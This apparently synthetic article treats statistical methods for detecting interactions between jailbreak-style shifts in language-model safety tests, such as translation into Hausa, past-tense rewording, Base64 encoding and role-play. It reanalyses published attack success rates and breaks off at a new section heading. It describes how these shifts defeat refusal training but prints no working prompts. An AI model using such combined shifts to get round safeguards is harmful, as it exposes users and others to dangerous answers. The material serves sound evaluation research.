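# Interaction effects when safety shifts are combined in tests of language models

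## Refusals, shift axes and what counts as more than the sum

A language model is a computer program that is first trained on a very large body of writing to continue text, then trained further to behave like an assistant. Part of the further training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for advice on committing a crime. Evaluators then test whether the model still refuses when a harmful request arrives in an unfamiliar form, such as in another language or inside a piece of fiction. A shift axis is one respect in which a test request differs from the requests that developers used in safety training. The unsafe-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

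Two shifts interact when combining them changes the unsafe-response rate by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose translation alone raises the rate by 5 percentage points and a fictional frame alone raises it by 10. Combining them might raise it by 15 points, or by 40, or by 6. An evaluator who varies one axis at a time measures the baseline and each shift alone, so they can only assume that the combined increase is 15 points. A factorial design requires more tests, but it lets the evaluator measure the combinations and distinguish these cases.

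"More" needs a careful definition, because the same four rates can show a large interaction on one scale and none on another.

### Why refusals may not carry over

Developers commonly teach refusals by fine-tuning. People, or another model, compare candidate replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely, which for a harmful request is a refusal. The model has to generalize from examples because it isn't given an explicit rule that covers every language and format. Safety training includes far fewer and less varied examples than pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of text.

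Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives. Models are trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. The second is mismatched generalization, where the model can understand and answer inputs that safety training never covered, and answers them as if it had no safety training.

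They tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all from 2023, with 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 25% of the prompts when given instructions based on competing objectives, and none when the meaning of those instructions was reversed. One test of mismatched generalization used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered 34% of the prompts when both request and reply were encoded. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo looked safer, answering 3%, but this was because it understood less. Of its replies, 91% were off topic or showed no understanding.

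Those models are outdated, but the two failure modes are still common explanations. The evidence for them was always somewhat indirect, since Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of the proprietary models they tested. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure as poorly understood.

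Mismatched generalization gives a reason to expect more failures when shifts are combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that a model can withstand several shifts separately but fail when they occur together, because each shift stays within the range that safety training covers and the combination falls outside it. Other outcomes are also possible. If translation alone already defeats most refusals, adding a fictional frame can defeat few more. And a model that can handle a rare language or a cipher may not understand a request that uses both.

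### The axes

On the language axis, an evaluator translates the request and changes nothing else. Most of the interest is in low-resource languages, which have little text in the model's training data. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) used Welsh and Tamil in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. These languages make up 0.012% and 0.047% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers often use for pretraining, compared with 43% for English.

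In role-play, the prompt assigns the model a character or a fictional scene and places the request inside it. A change of tense turns a question about how to do something into a question about how people did it. Encoding replaces plain words with a cipher or a computer text format, in the request, the reply or both. An evaluator varies the number of turns by spreading a request over several messages. Context length, which is separate from the number of turns, is the amount of text, often harmless, before the request. On the image axis, some or all of the request's words appear in a picture.

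Broomfield and colleagues usefully divide this list into shifts that change only the structure of a request and shifts that can also change its meaning. Translation, ciphers, extra turns and pictures of text keep the meaning, so a different reply must come from the structure. Competing-objectives prompts, which include much role-play, can change the meaning a good deal. Broomfield and colleagues also count tense as a structural change, which is more debatable because a question about the past is a slightly different question, and a true answer to it may be less useful to someone planning a crime.

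Any of these shifts can also lower the unsafe-response rate by making the request hard to understand, so careful experimenters record the comprehension rate, the share of requests that the model understood whether or not it complied. Wei and colleagues did something similar, sorting replies by hand into refusals, on-topic harmful answers and unclear cases. Without such a record, readers cannot tell whether a model recognized a request as harmful or failed to understand it.

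### The two-by-two table

The smallest experiment that can detect an interaction has four cells, each a different combination of settings. Here p is the unsafe-response rate, with one digit for each shift (0 if absent, 1 if present).

| | Second shift absent | Second shift present |
|---|---|---|
| First shift absent | p00 | p01 |
| First shift present | p10 | p11 |

The first shift alone adds p10 − p00 to the baseline, and the second alone adds p01 − p00. The additive expectation for the combination is the baseline plus both effects:

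p00 + (p10 − p00) + (p01 − p00) = p10 + p01 − p00

Subtracting this from the observed combined rate gives the interaction contrast:

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

The name comes from epidemiology, where *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) uses it for this quantity. A value of zero means the effects add. A positive value is super-additive and a negative one sub-additive, as defined in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014). The quantity can also be written as (p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00), which is the effect of the first shift when the second is present minus its effect when the second is absent. If the shifts are role-play and Hausa, it is how much larger the effect of role-play is in Hausa than in English. Swapping the two shifts gives the same number.

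Each rate is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If n prompts in a cell give independent results, the variance of that cell's rate is p(1 − p)/n. Variances add even where the rates carry minus signs, so the standard error of the contrast is

√[ p00(1 − p00)/n00 + p10(1 − p10)/n10 + p01(1 − p01)/n01 + p11(1 − p11)/n11 ]

An interaction is a difference between differences, so its estimate includes the sampling noise of all four cells. With n prompts in each cell, its standard error is at most 1/√n, which it reaches when all four rates are 50%. A hundred prompts per cell can therefore leave a standard error of 10 points and a 95% interval of about 20 points either way. Narrowing that interval to 5 points either way can take about 1,500 prompts per cell.

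The encoding results of Wei and colleagues happen to form a table of this kind. GPT-4 answered 1 of the 32 prompts in plain form, 3 when only the request was encoded, 2 when only the reply was, and 11 when both were. The additive expectation is 4 prompts, so the contrast is 7 out of 32, or 22 points. The formula gives a standard error of 11 points and a 95% interval from about zero to 44. Claude v1.3 answered 0, 0, 1 and 12 prompts in the same conditions, for a contrast of 34 points with a standard error of 9. That standard error is too small, because the formula assigns zero variance to a cell with no unsafe replies, yet a model with a true rate of 9% would still answer none of 32 prompts about one time in twenty.

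Assuming that the four cells are independent usually overstates the standard error of the interaction contrast. Evaluators tend to run the same prompts in every cell, as Wei and colleagues did, and a model that refuses a request in one form will often refuse it in another. It is better to score each prompt separately as y11 − y10 − y01 + y00, where y is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the interaction contrast, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. If the four cells have equal variances and every pair of cells has correlation ρ, this standard error is √(1 − ρ) times the one calculated under independence. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces it by 29%. If the correlations differ between pairs, it can in principle be larger than under independence.

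Published tables of rates seldom allow this calculation because they don't show which prompts failed under which conditions. The counts can sometimes narrow the range of possible results. If no encoding ever turned an answer back into a refusal, the GPT-4 counts fit only a few patterns across prompts, and the paired standard error is between 7 and 9 points instead of 11. The interaction is then reasonably clear of zero.

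With repeated sampling, by contrast, the four-cell formula usually overstates precision if n is the number of replies. An evaluator who draws ten replies to each of 100 prompts has 1,000 replies, but replies to the same prompt resemble each other, so they aren't 1,000 independent observations.

### Four yardsticks

The contrast above is measured in percentage points. Another common scale is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rate of answering. It is zero at a rate of 50%, negative below that and positive above, and it has no upper or lower limit. One can think of it as a score for the model's tendency to answer. A small change in this score changes the rate much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

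Suppose a model's baseline log-odds of an unsafe response are −4, a rate of 1.8%, and each of two shifts adds 2. Either shift alone brings the log-odds to −2, a rate of 11.9%, and both together bring them to 0, a rate of 50%. The additive expectation is 11.9 + 11.9 − 1.8 = 22.0%, so the interaction is 28 percentage points. In log-odds, the interaction is zero by construction. The results differ because the curve that converts log-odds to rates is steeper between −2 and 0 than between −4 and −2, so the second shift raises the rate more than the first.

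With 100 separate prompts in each cell, the 28 points would have a standard error of about 7, and few readers would doubt them. The standard error of the interaction in log-odds is the square root of the sum of 1/[np(1 − p)] over the cells, which is 0.9 here. Most of that comes from the baseline cell, where fewer than two unsafe replies are expected. This is a practical problem with well-trained models, because the log-odds scale depends most on the cell with the fewest unsafe replies. If a cell has none, its log-odds are minus infinity. Analysts often add half a reply to each count to avoid this, but the results from small tables then depend on the adjustment.

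GPT-4's encoding results show how the choice of scale matters in real data. The interaction was borderline significant at 22 percentage points, but in log-odds it was 0.9 with a standard error of 1.4, which is no evidence of an interaction. If the effects added in log-odds, the combined rate would be 18%. The observed rate was 34%, but with 32 prompts the gap could easily be chance.

A third yardstick comes from pharmacology and toxicology, where it goes by the name of Bliss independence. Suppose that shift A alone makes the model answer a share a of requests and shift B a share b, by separate routes. A request stays refused only if both routes fail, which happens with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The expected combined rate is then

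1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

*An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* illustrates independent routes with two poisons that damage different vital systems in the same organism. In the worked example, the independent-routes rule predicts 22.4%, close to the additive expectation, because ab is small when both rates are small. The rule doesn't include a baseline, so applying it to raw rates counts the baseline twice. Calculating the share still refused as (1 − a)(1 − b)/(1 − p00) corrects this and lowers the prediction to 21.0%.

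The best-single rule is weaker than all of these. Under it, a combination counts as synergistic if its rate is higher than that of the stronger shift alone, here 50% against 11.9%. Foucquier and Guedj (2015) review the same rule for medicines in *Analysis of drug combinations*. They conclude that a combination that passes is better than either drug alone, but that passing is very limited evidence of synergy unless one of the drugs is known to have no effect by itself. Two shifts whose effects simply add will always pass, given enough data.

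Wei and colleagues also combined encoding with two kinds of instruction based on competing objectives. On GPT-4 the three parts alone scored 34%, 25% and 22%, and the combination scored 56%, so it clearly wins by the best-single rule. The additive expectation for three shifts is their sum minus twice the baseline, which is 75% here. The combination fell 19 points short of that, though the standard error is about 17 points. On Claude v1.3 the parts scored 38%, 16% and 0%, and the combination scored 66% against an additive expectation of 53%. The paper's conclusion that combinations make the strongest attacks is right, but its published rates do not show whether those combinations exceed the sum of their parts.

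Two shifts may have a truly super-additive effect in percentage points without any joint mechanism. Foucquier and Guedj describe a drug that produces 25% of an effect at 4 units and 91% at 8 units. Someone who splits the 8 units between two tubes and treats them as different drugs will expect a combined effect of 50%, and will wrongly conclude from the 91% that the drugs are synergistic. Two mild role-play instructions could produce the same pattern if both add to the same underlying push and their sum crosses the steep part of the dose-response curve.

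The percentage-point scale still has a concrete meaning that the log-odds scale lacks. Suppose that every prompt gets a fixed reply in each cell, and that no shift ever restores a refusal. Then the share of prompts that at least one shift unlocks on its own is at most p10 + p01 − p00, and any excess in the combined rate must come from prompts that only the combination unlocks. In the worked example, these would make up at least 28% of all prompts and at most 38%, which is the combination's lead over the more effective single shift. A one-axis-at-a-time test would record all of them as safely refused. For GPT-4 and encoding, the same reasoning gives 7 or 8 prompts out of 32. An evaluator who has recorded replies prompt by prompt can count these prompts directly and doesn't need the bounds.

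VanderWeele and Knol make a parallel case in public health, where the additive scale indicates how many people an intervention would help. In their example, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The contrast is about 3 percentage points, which is clearly super-additive. Yet the two exposures together multiply the risk by 41, less than the 52 expected from multiplying their separate risk ratios. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives than starting with nonsmokers' homes, but a reader who saw only the ratios would conclude the opposite. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both an additive and a multiplicative measure in nearly every case.

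### Ceilings and floors

Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, and this alone can determine the sign of an interaction. Suppose the two shifts in the worked example, each still worth 2 in log-odds, are applied to a model that already answers half of all harmful requests. Either shift alone raises the rate to 88.1%, and both together raise it to 98.2%. The additive expectation is 126.2%, which is impossible, so the interaction has to be negative. It is −28 points, the same size as the earlier result but with the opposite sign. The middle column below starts from 11.9%.

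| | Low baseline | Middle baseline | High baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shift | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| Either shift alone | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| Both shifts | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Additive expectation | 22.0% | 88.1% | 126.2% |
| Interaction in percentage points | +28.0 | 0 | −28.0 |
| Interaction in log-odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent-routes expectation, a + b − ab | 22.4% | 75.0% | 98.6% |
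| Lead over the better single shift, in points | 38.1 | 38.1 | 10.1 |

The shifts have the same effect on the log-odds in every column. Measured in points, their combined effect is super-additive, additive or sub-additive depending on how safe the model was to begin with. The middle column shows 13 points of excess under the independent-routes rule but none under the additive rule, and every column shows synergy under the best-single rule. So two papers may report opposite interactions for the same pair of shifts, even though the shifts have the same effect on the log-odds in both, if one tested a strong model and the other a weak one.

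Readers of published tables can check whether p10 + p01 − p00 is 100% or more. If it is, a super-additive result is arithmetically impossible, and readers can learn little about the shifts from a sub-additive one. A sub-additive result also doesn't mean the combination is safe. In the right-hand column, 98% of requests get an unsafe answer when the shifts are combined.

Floors cause the opposite problem. If a model refuses everything under each shift alone, the additive expectation is zero, and a single unsafe reply to the combination counts as super-additive. Yet each shift may have moved the model most of the way toward answering without changing the rate. A model can also be at the floor because it doesn't understand the prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, 0%, 0% and 3% of the prompts in the four encoding cells, which gives an interaction of 6 percentage points. But 47% to 91% of its replies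 in the three encoded cells were unclear, so the interaction is not a useful measure of refusals.

Scoring rules can also push results toward a limit. Some evaluators send each prompt several times and count it as unsafe if any reply is unsafe; Broomfield and colleagues do this with three runs in their image experiments. If each reply is independently unsafe with probability p, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in three runs is 1 − (1 − p)³. If every prompt had the same underlying rate, this rule would turn the middle column's 11.9%, 50% and 88.1% into 31.7%, 87.5% and 99.8%. The interaction would go from zero to −44 points with no change in the model.

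### Removable and crossover interactions

An interaction is removable if some rescaling that keeps the order of the rates makes it disappear. The interaction in the worked example is removable because it disappears when percentages are converted to log-odds. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The same increase in speed therefore saves different amounts of time, and neither speed nor time is the true scale.

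Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, brought this point from measurement theory to psychologists who study memory. They often measured the probability of recall and drew conclusions about something unobserved, such as the quality of the stored information. If we know only that better information means better recall, different curves linking the two can preserve, erase or reverse the same interaction, even if we also know that the curve is S-shaped. Only a crossover interaction, where a factor's effect changes direction depending on the other factor, survives every such rescaling.

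In a crossover for refusals, role-play might raise the unsafe-response rate from 5% to 20% in English but lower it from 30% to 15% in another language. No rescaling that keeps the order of the rates can make these effects equal, because one is a rise and the other is a fall. Such a result would be hard to explain as role-play moving the model in the same direction along one curve, and would suggest that role-play works differently in the other language, perhaps by confusing the model.

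The same logic complicates the threshold hypothesis. When each shift alone raises the rate, and the combination raises it more than either does alone, there is always a scale on which the effects add, however large the excess. A result can stay super-additive under every rescaling only if one of the shifts alone has no effect or lowers the rate. An example would be an encoding that makes a model safer in plain English but less safe inside a long conversation.

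The case where a shift alone does nothing needs particular caution. Wagenmakers and colleagues call it borderline because it depends on showing that an effect is exactly zero, and small effects are very hard to detect near a floor or ceiling. For Claude v1.3, for example, encoding the request alone left the count at 0 of 32, but encoding the request when the reply was already encoded raised it from 1 to 12. Encoding the request seems to matter only when the reply is encoded too, though a real difference of several percentage points could still produce the two zeros. True crossovers also seem to be rare. Among 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of one psychology journal, Wagenmakers and colleagues classed only 4 as nonremovable.

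A table with at least three settings on each axis can show an interaction that no rescaling removes, even though no effect changes direction. Loftus gives the test for this, called double cancellation, which compares the order of particular pairs of cells.

Statisticians disagree about how much weight to give this. Loftus held that a response probability matters only for what it reveals about an underlying process. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, are less strict. They accept that crossovers could be called the only essential interactions, but warn that researchers who considered only crossovers would miss other interesting and important interactions. They also consider it a mistake to make effects additive by using a scale that is very hard to interpret.

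For safety tests their position seems better, at least when the question is how many harmful requests get through. The unsafe-response rate matters in its own right, and a 28-point increase means 28 more harmful answers per hundred requests, however refusals work. Loftus's caution applies in full once someone uses those 28 points to argue that two shifts jointly break a mechanism that neither affects alone. That claim requires a crossover, a failed double-cancellation test, or independent grounds for choosing one scale over the others. For a crossover, both opposing effects must also differ from zero by more than noise would explain. With 32 prompts in a cell, one or two replies can easily produce a reversal of a few points.

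## Language and tense: a two-by-four experiment in Hausa and English

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three leading models of late 2025 on every combination of two languages and four temporal framings. They asked whether a low-resource language and a historical framing together create "super-additive" risks. Their tables are complete enough to compute the interaction contrast, which shows no super-additive effect for Hausa combined with the past tense. The strongest signs of such an effect come from a more convoluted framing, but with 60 requests in each cell they could easily be noise.

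### Tense as a shift axis

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) drew attention to tense as a weak point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, 57% when each was rewritten once, and 88% at least once when each was rewritten 20 times. Between direct requests and 20 rewritings, the rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B. The future tense had a weaker effect, reaching 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion guessed that this is because training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or because models may treat questions about history as more benign.

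Those models are now outdated, and the gap was easy to close in at least one of them. When refusals of past-tense requests made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafe-response rate fell from 74% to zero. Its refusal rate for harmless borderline requests also rose, from 3% to 22%.

Rewriting a request in the past tense usually also turns it from a command into a question. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated the two changes. In one experiment they trained a Llama-3.1-8B base model on safety examples that were all commands. They counted a request as answered if any of ten replies was unsafe. The model answered none of the harmful commands, 38% of present-tense questions, 40% of future-tense questions and 58% of past-tense questions. Turning commands into questions therefore accounted for most of the effect in that model, and the past tense added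 20 percentage points over the present tense.

The framings in the Hausa experiment also change several things at once. Said and Sani's present-tense requests ask directly how to do something. In their examples, the past and future versions name a number of years and ask how other people did it or will do it. The fourth framing, temporal displacement, refers to both the past and the future while asking about today. An interaction between Hausa and "the past tense" is therefore an interaction with all the changes in that framing, not with tense alone.

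### Requests, models and scoring

Said and Sani wrote 60 base requests set in Nigeria, covering financial crime, social engineering, violence and political manipulation. Native Hausa speakers drafted the Hausa versions, adapting the phrasing to sound natural. Two languages and four framings give eight versions of each request, or 480 prompts. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each received all 480, for 1,440 replies.

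Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was safe. Two human experts also labelled a sample of 270 replies, and the judge matched the human labels on 234 of them, or 86.7%. It missed 26 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. Said and Sani's figures imply that the humans labelled about 195 replies unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of violations. They describe this as missing one violation in ten, but 26 is a tenth of all 270 replies. Nearly three in ten of the replies that the judge labelled safe were unsafe according to the humans.

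Errors at the same rates in every cell would shrink all the interaction contrasts by about a quarter without changing their signs. Errors that depend on the language or framing could distort the contrasts more, and Said and Sani report agreement only for the sample as a whole. In a further check on 150 replies, they found signs that the Gemini judge favored a related model. It rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Both judges gave Claude the same overall rate. If the sample was split evenly between the models, the gap for Gemini 3 Pro is only four replies.

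### The rates

Said and Sani report the share of safe replies. Subtracting from 100 gives these unsafe-response rates, in percent:

| Model | Language | Present | Past | Future | Temporal displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | English | 38.3 | 83.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Hausa | 70.0 | 85.0 | 43.3 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | English | 73.3 | 91.7 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hausa | 66.7 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 86.7 |
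| Claude Opus 4.5 | English | 60.0 | 85.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hausa | 51.7 | 78.3 | 23.3 | 68.3 |

The past-tense framing raises the rate in all six rows, by 15 to 45 points. The future-tense framing lowers it in all six, though for GPT-5.1 in English the drop is a single reply. Hausa has no consistent effect. It makes GPT-5.1 much less safe in the present tense, while Gemini and Claude appear slightly safer in Hausa under every framing except temporal displacement.

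Even the baseline rates are high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's models nearly all refused at least 94% of direct requests, while these three much newer models answered between 38% and 73%. The choice of requests probably explains much of the difference. Said and Sani report that two of their topics, cheating in exams and tampering with utility meters, drew unsafe replies more than 75% of the time. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested more extreme requests in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied when asked to persuade people on topics such as radicalization, though Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request. This agrees with Said and Sani's finding that Gemini was the least safe of their three models.

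High baselines matter here because they leave less room for a combination to exceed the sum of its parts.

### Nine interaction contrasts

With English present tense as the baseline, there are three contrasts per model, one for each of the other framings combined with Hausa. Standard errors are in brackets and assume independent cells.

| Model | Framing combined with Hausa | Additive expectation | Observed | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
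|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Past | 115.0% | 85.0% | −30.0 (10.9) | −1.20 (0.63) |
| GPT-5.1 | Future | 68.3% | 43.3% | −25.0 (12.4) | −1.04 (0.54) |
| GPT-5.1 | Temporal displacement | 91.7% | 78.3% | −13.3 (11.9) | −0.44 (0.56) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Past | 85.0% | 83.3% | −1.7 (10.3) | −0.47 (0.71) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Future | 51.7% | 51.7% | 0.0 (12.3) | +0.05 (0.54) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Temporal displacement | 68.3% | 86.7% | +18.3 (11.0) | +1.09 (0.63) |
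| Claude Opus 4.5 | Past | 76.7% | 78.3% | +1.7 (11.5) | −0.11 (0.60) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Future | 35.0% | 23.3% | −11.7 (12.3) | −0.58 (0.55) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Temporal displacement | 55.0% | 68.3% | +13.3 (12.5) | +0.56 (0.53) |

With a standard error of 11 or 12 points, a contrast has to be well over 20 points to be distinguishable from chance. Only two are that large, both for GPT-5.1 and both negative. The past-tense contrast is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about once in 170 times. Across nine contrasts, the chance of at least one this extreme is roughly 5%. The future-tense contrast only just passes the usual 5% threshold, even before adjusting for the number of contrasts.

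GPT-5.1's three contrasts also share a baseline, so they aren't independent evidence. Each is the effect of Hausa in another framing minus its effect in the present tense, where it is largest, at 32 points. If chance inflated the present-tense effect, it lowered all three contrasts. A single test of whether the effect of Hausa is the same in all four framings doesn't use the present tense as a baseline. It gives p-values of about 0.04 for GPT-5.1, 0.15 for Gemini and 0.23 for Claude.

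These standard errors are probably too large, since the same 60 requests appear in every cell. A correlation of about 0.27 between cells, which is a modest assumption, would bring Gemini's +18 to the 5% threshold. Claude's +13 would need a correlation of about 0.7. The published tables don't show the actual correlations.

### Why Hausa adds so little to the past tense in GPT-5.1

The 100% ceiling accounts for half of the −30-point contrast. The additive expectation is 115%, so the contrast would have been −15 points even if GPT-5.1 had answered every request in past-tense Hausa.

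GPT-5.1 refused 37 of the 60 requests in plain English. Hausa alone unlocked at least 19 of these and the past tense alone at least 27, so each shift on its own must have unlocked at least 9 of the same requests. Adding the two effects counts those requests twice. The independent-routes rule, corrected for the baseline, allows for such overlap and predicts a combined rate of 92%. The observed rate was 85%, which is 7 points lower with a standard error of about 5, so the two shifts could simply unlock many of the same requests. In log-odds the contrast is still negative, but it is less than two standard errors from zero.

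This combination would count as synergistic under the best-single rule, since 85.0% is higher than the 83.3% for the past tense alone, but the difference is one reply out of 60.

This kind of overlap could arise if refusal needs two internal signals together, because losing either one would be enough to get the request answered, and losing the second would gain an attacker little. In a small model, Gemma-2 2B, Klerings and colleagues found that refusal seems to depend on one signal for harmful content and another for the form of a command. When they strengthened the command signal, the model refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in another grammatical form, but only about half of the harmless requests on similar topics that it had previously answered.

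Hausa might weaken a model's internal signal that a request is harmful. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured the average difference in internal activity between harmful and harmless English requests, and how much of that difference was present in Hausa. For literal translations, it was about 1% in Qwen2.5 and slightly below zero in Mistral and Llama. Extending this to GPT-5.1 is speculative, because the study used much smaller open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured internal activity, not replies. A weaker signal also doesn't explain why Gemini and Claude were no less safe in Hausa in the present tense.

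The future-tense contrast for GPT-5.1 needs a different explanation, because none of the rates involved is near 0% or 100%. The future framing has almost no effect in English, but in Hausa it lowers the unsafe-response rate by 27 points, which removes most of the increase caused by translation. If that result is real, the interaction is protective, and someone who tested the future tense only in English would have missed it.

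### Temporal displacement

Gemini's result for temporal displacement comes closest in the experiment to the pattern the threshold hypothesis predicts. Displacement alone raised the unsafe-response rate from 73.3% to 75.0%, and Hausa alone lowered it to 66.7%. Together they raised it to 86.7%. An evaluator who tested each shift separately would have concluded that neither made much difference.

Claude shows the same pattern more weakly. In both models, the point estimates for the effect of Hausa change direction, from protective in the present tense to harmful under displacement. This makes them crossover interactions, which no rescaling can remove, but the effects are small and none differs clearly from zero. They are −7 points (standard error 8) and +12 points (standard error 7) for Gemini, and −8 and +5 points (standard errors about 9) for Claude. GPT-5.1's contrast for the same combination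 is negative.

### "Complex interference"

Said and Sani expected the two vulnerabilities to multiply, but they concluded that the combinations show "Complex Interference", sometimes amplifying a weakness and sometimes cancelling it. This description is more accurate than a general claim of super-additive risk, and it has some support, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini differ by 32 points in their contrasts for temporal displacement, with a standard error of 16. Said and Sani deserve credit for running a full factorial design and publishing every cell, which made these recalculations possible.

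Said and Sani's examples are less convincing. One of their two leading examples of "destructive" interference is Gemini with English and the past tense, where 91.7% of replies were unsafe. English is the baseline language, so only the tense has shifted. Said and Sani argue that English lets the model understand the request precisely, while the historical framing makes it less likely to refuse. If Hausa is instead treated as the baseline and English as the shift, the contrast is +1.7 points, which is one reply. The other example, GPT-5.1 with Hausa and the past tense, is the most strongly sub-additive combination in the experiment.

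The example of "constructive" interference is better. Claude gave unsafe replies to only 23.3% of future-tense requests in Hausa, the lowest rate in the study. Said and Sani suggest that an unfamiliar language and a speculative question each make the model less certain, and that the two kinds of uncertainty reinforce each other. Claude was 20 points safer on future-tense requests in Hausa than in English, with a standard error of 8, so the extra caution is reasonably well supported. It is much less clear that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the two separate effects, because adding them predicts an unsafe rate of 35.0%, and the observed rate is 11.7 points lower, a difference of about one standard error.

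Said and Sani also emphasize a 9.2-fold difference in safety between the best and worst configurations. That figure compares Claude in future-tense Hausa with Gemini in past-tense English, so it combines differences between models, languages and framings. A difference this large can arise without any interaction.

They propose that separate filters act at different stages, one responding to language as the model splits text into pieces and another responding to the meaning of the request. They inferred this from the models' replies alone and left examining the models' internals to future work.

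### Errors in the text

The paper's abstract gives Claude's safe rates as 45.0% in Hausa and 36.7% in English, but its tables give 44.6% and 37.1%. The difference is one reply in each language, and the abstract figures are the same in the revised version that Said and Sani posted on 4 January 2026. The abstract also describes Claude as "significantly safer" in Hausa. The gap in the tables is 7.5 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is not statistically significant unless pairing the requests lowers the standard error enough.

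A more serious problem is that the reported counts of drift are lower than the paper's own tables imply. Drift is the paper's term for a model giving a safe reply in English and an unsafe one to the same request in Hausa. The paper reports 18 such cases for GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 gave 109 safe replies in English and 74 in Hausa, so there must be at least 35. Across the three models, the paper reports 35 cases and a drift rate of 13.5%, but the tables imply at least 45 cases and a rate of at least 17%. Better standard errors would require these request-by-request comparisons, so it would be unwise to calculate them from the reported drift figures.

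The discussion of the most dangerous configurations also omits Gemini in Hausa with temporal displacement, which was only 13.3% safe. It belongs between two configurations that are listed consecutively, Gemini in past-tense English (8.3% safe) and GPT-5.1 in past-tense Hausa (15.0%). The largest positive contrast in the study comes from the omitted cell, which was the best evidence Said and Sani had for a super-additive effect.

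None of these errors affects the contrasts, because the cell rates are consistent with one another. Each rate converts to a whole number of replies out of 60, and the unsafe replies add up to the reported total of 933.

### Caution or confusion

Claude's lower rates in Hausa could mean that it recognized more of the requests as harmful, or that it was unsure what they meant. Said and Sani favor the second explanation, but they recorded no comprehension rate and included no harmless requests for comparison. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that an untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared very safe in Hausa when judged only by refusals, but this reflected its limited ability to write Hausa. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) recommends publishing comprehension rates alongside any measure of refusal or harm.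 In that study, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave few harmful answers in Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and English even though it understood the requests well.

Comprehension could also affect the interaction if a complicated framing is harder to follow in Hausa than in English. But that can't easily explain the positive contrasts for temporal displacement, since poor comprehension should lead to fewer harmful answers.

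### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the two-by-four design. In the closest later test, reported in *LSR* (2026), Faruna gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful requests in January 2026. The model refused about 90% in English and 40% in Hausa. However, the English requests were direct, while the Hausa ones used culturally familiar framings such as folklore or historical drama, so the test compares the cell of the two-by-two table with neither shift to the cell with both. Faruna suggests that framing and language interact, but the interaction contrast can't be calculated without rates for each shift alone. The scoring also relies mainly on English refusal phrases, so it can count a refusal written in Hausa as compliance.

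Said and Sani released their prompts and code, so other researchers could rerun the experiment on newer models, but they withheld the models' replies. A rerun would need about 170 requests in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as large as Gemini's +18 points, or fewer if replies to the same request are correlated across cells.

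## Role-play instructions in low-resource languages

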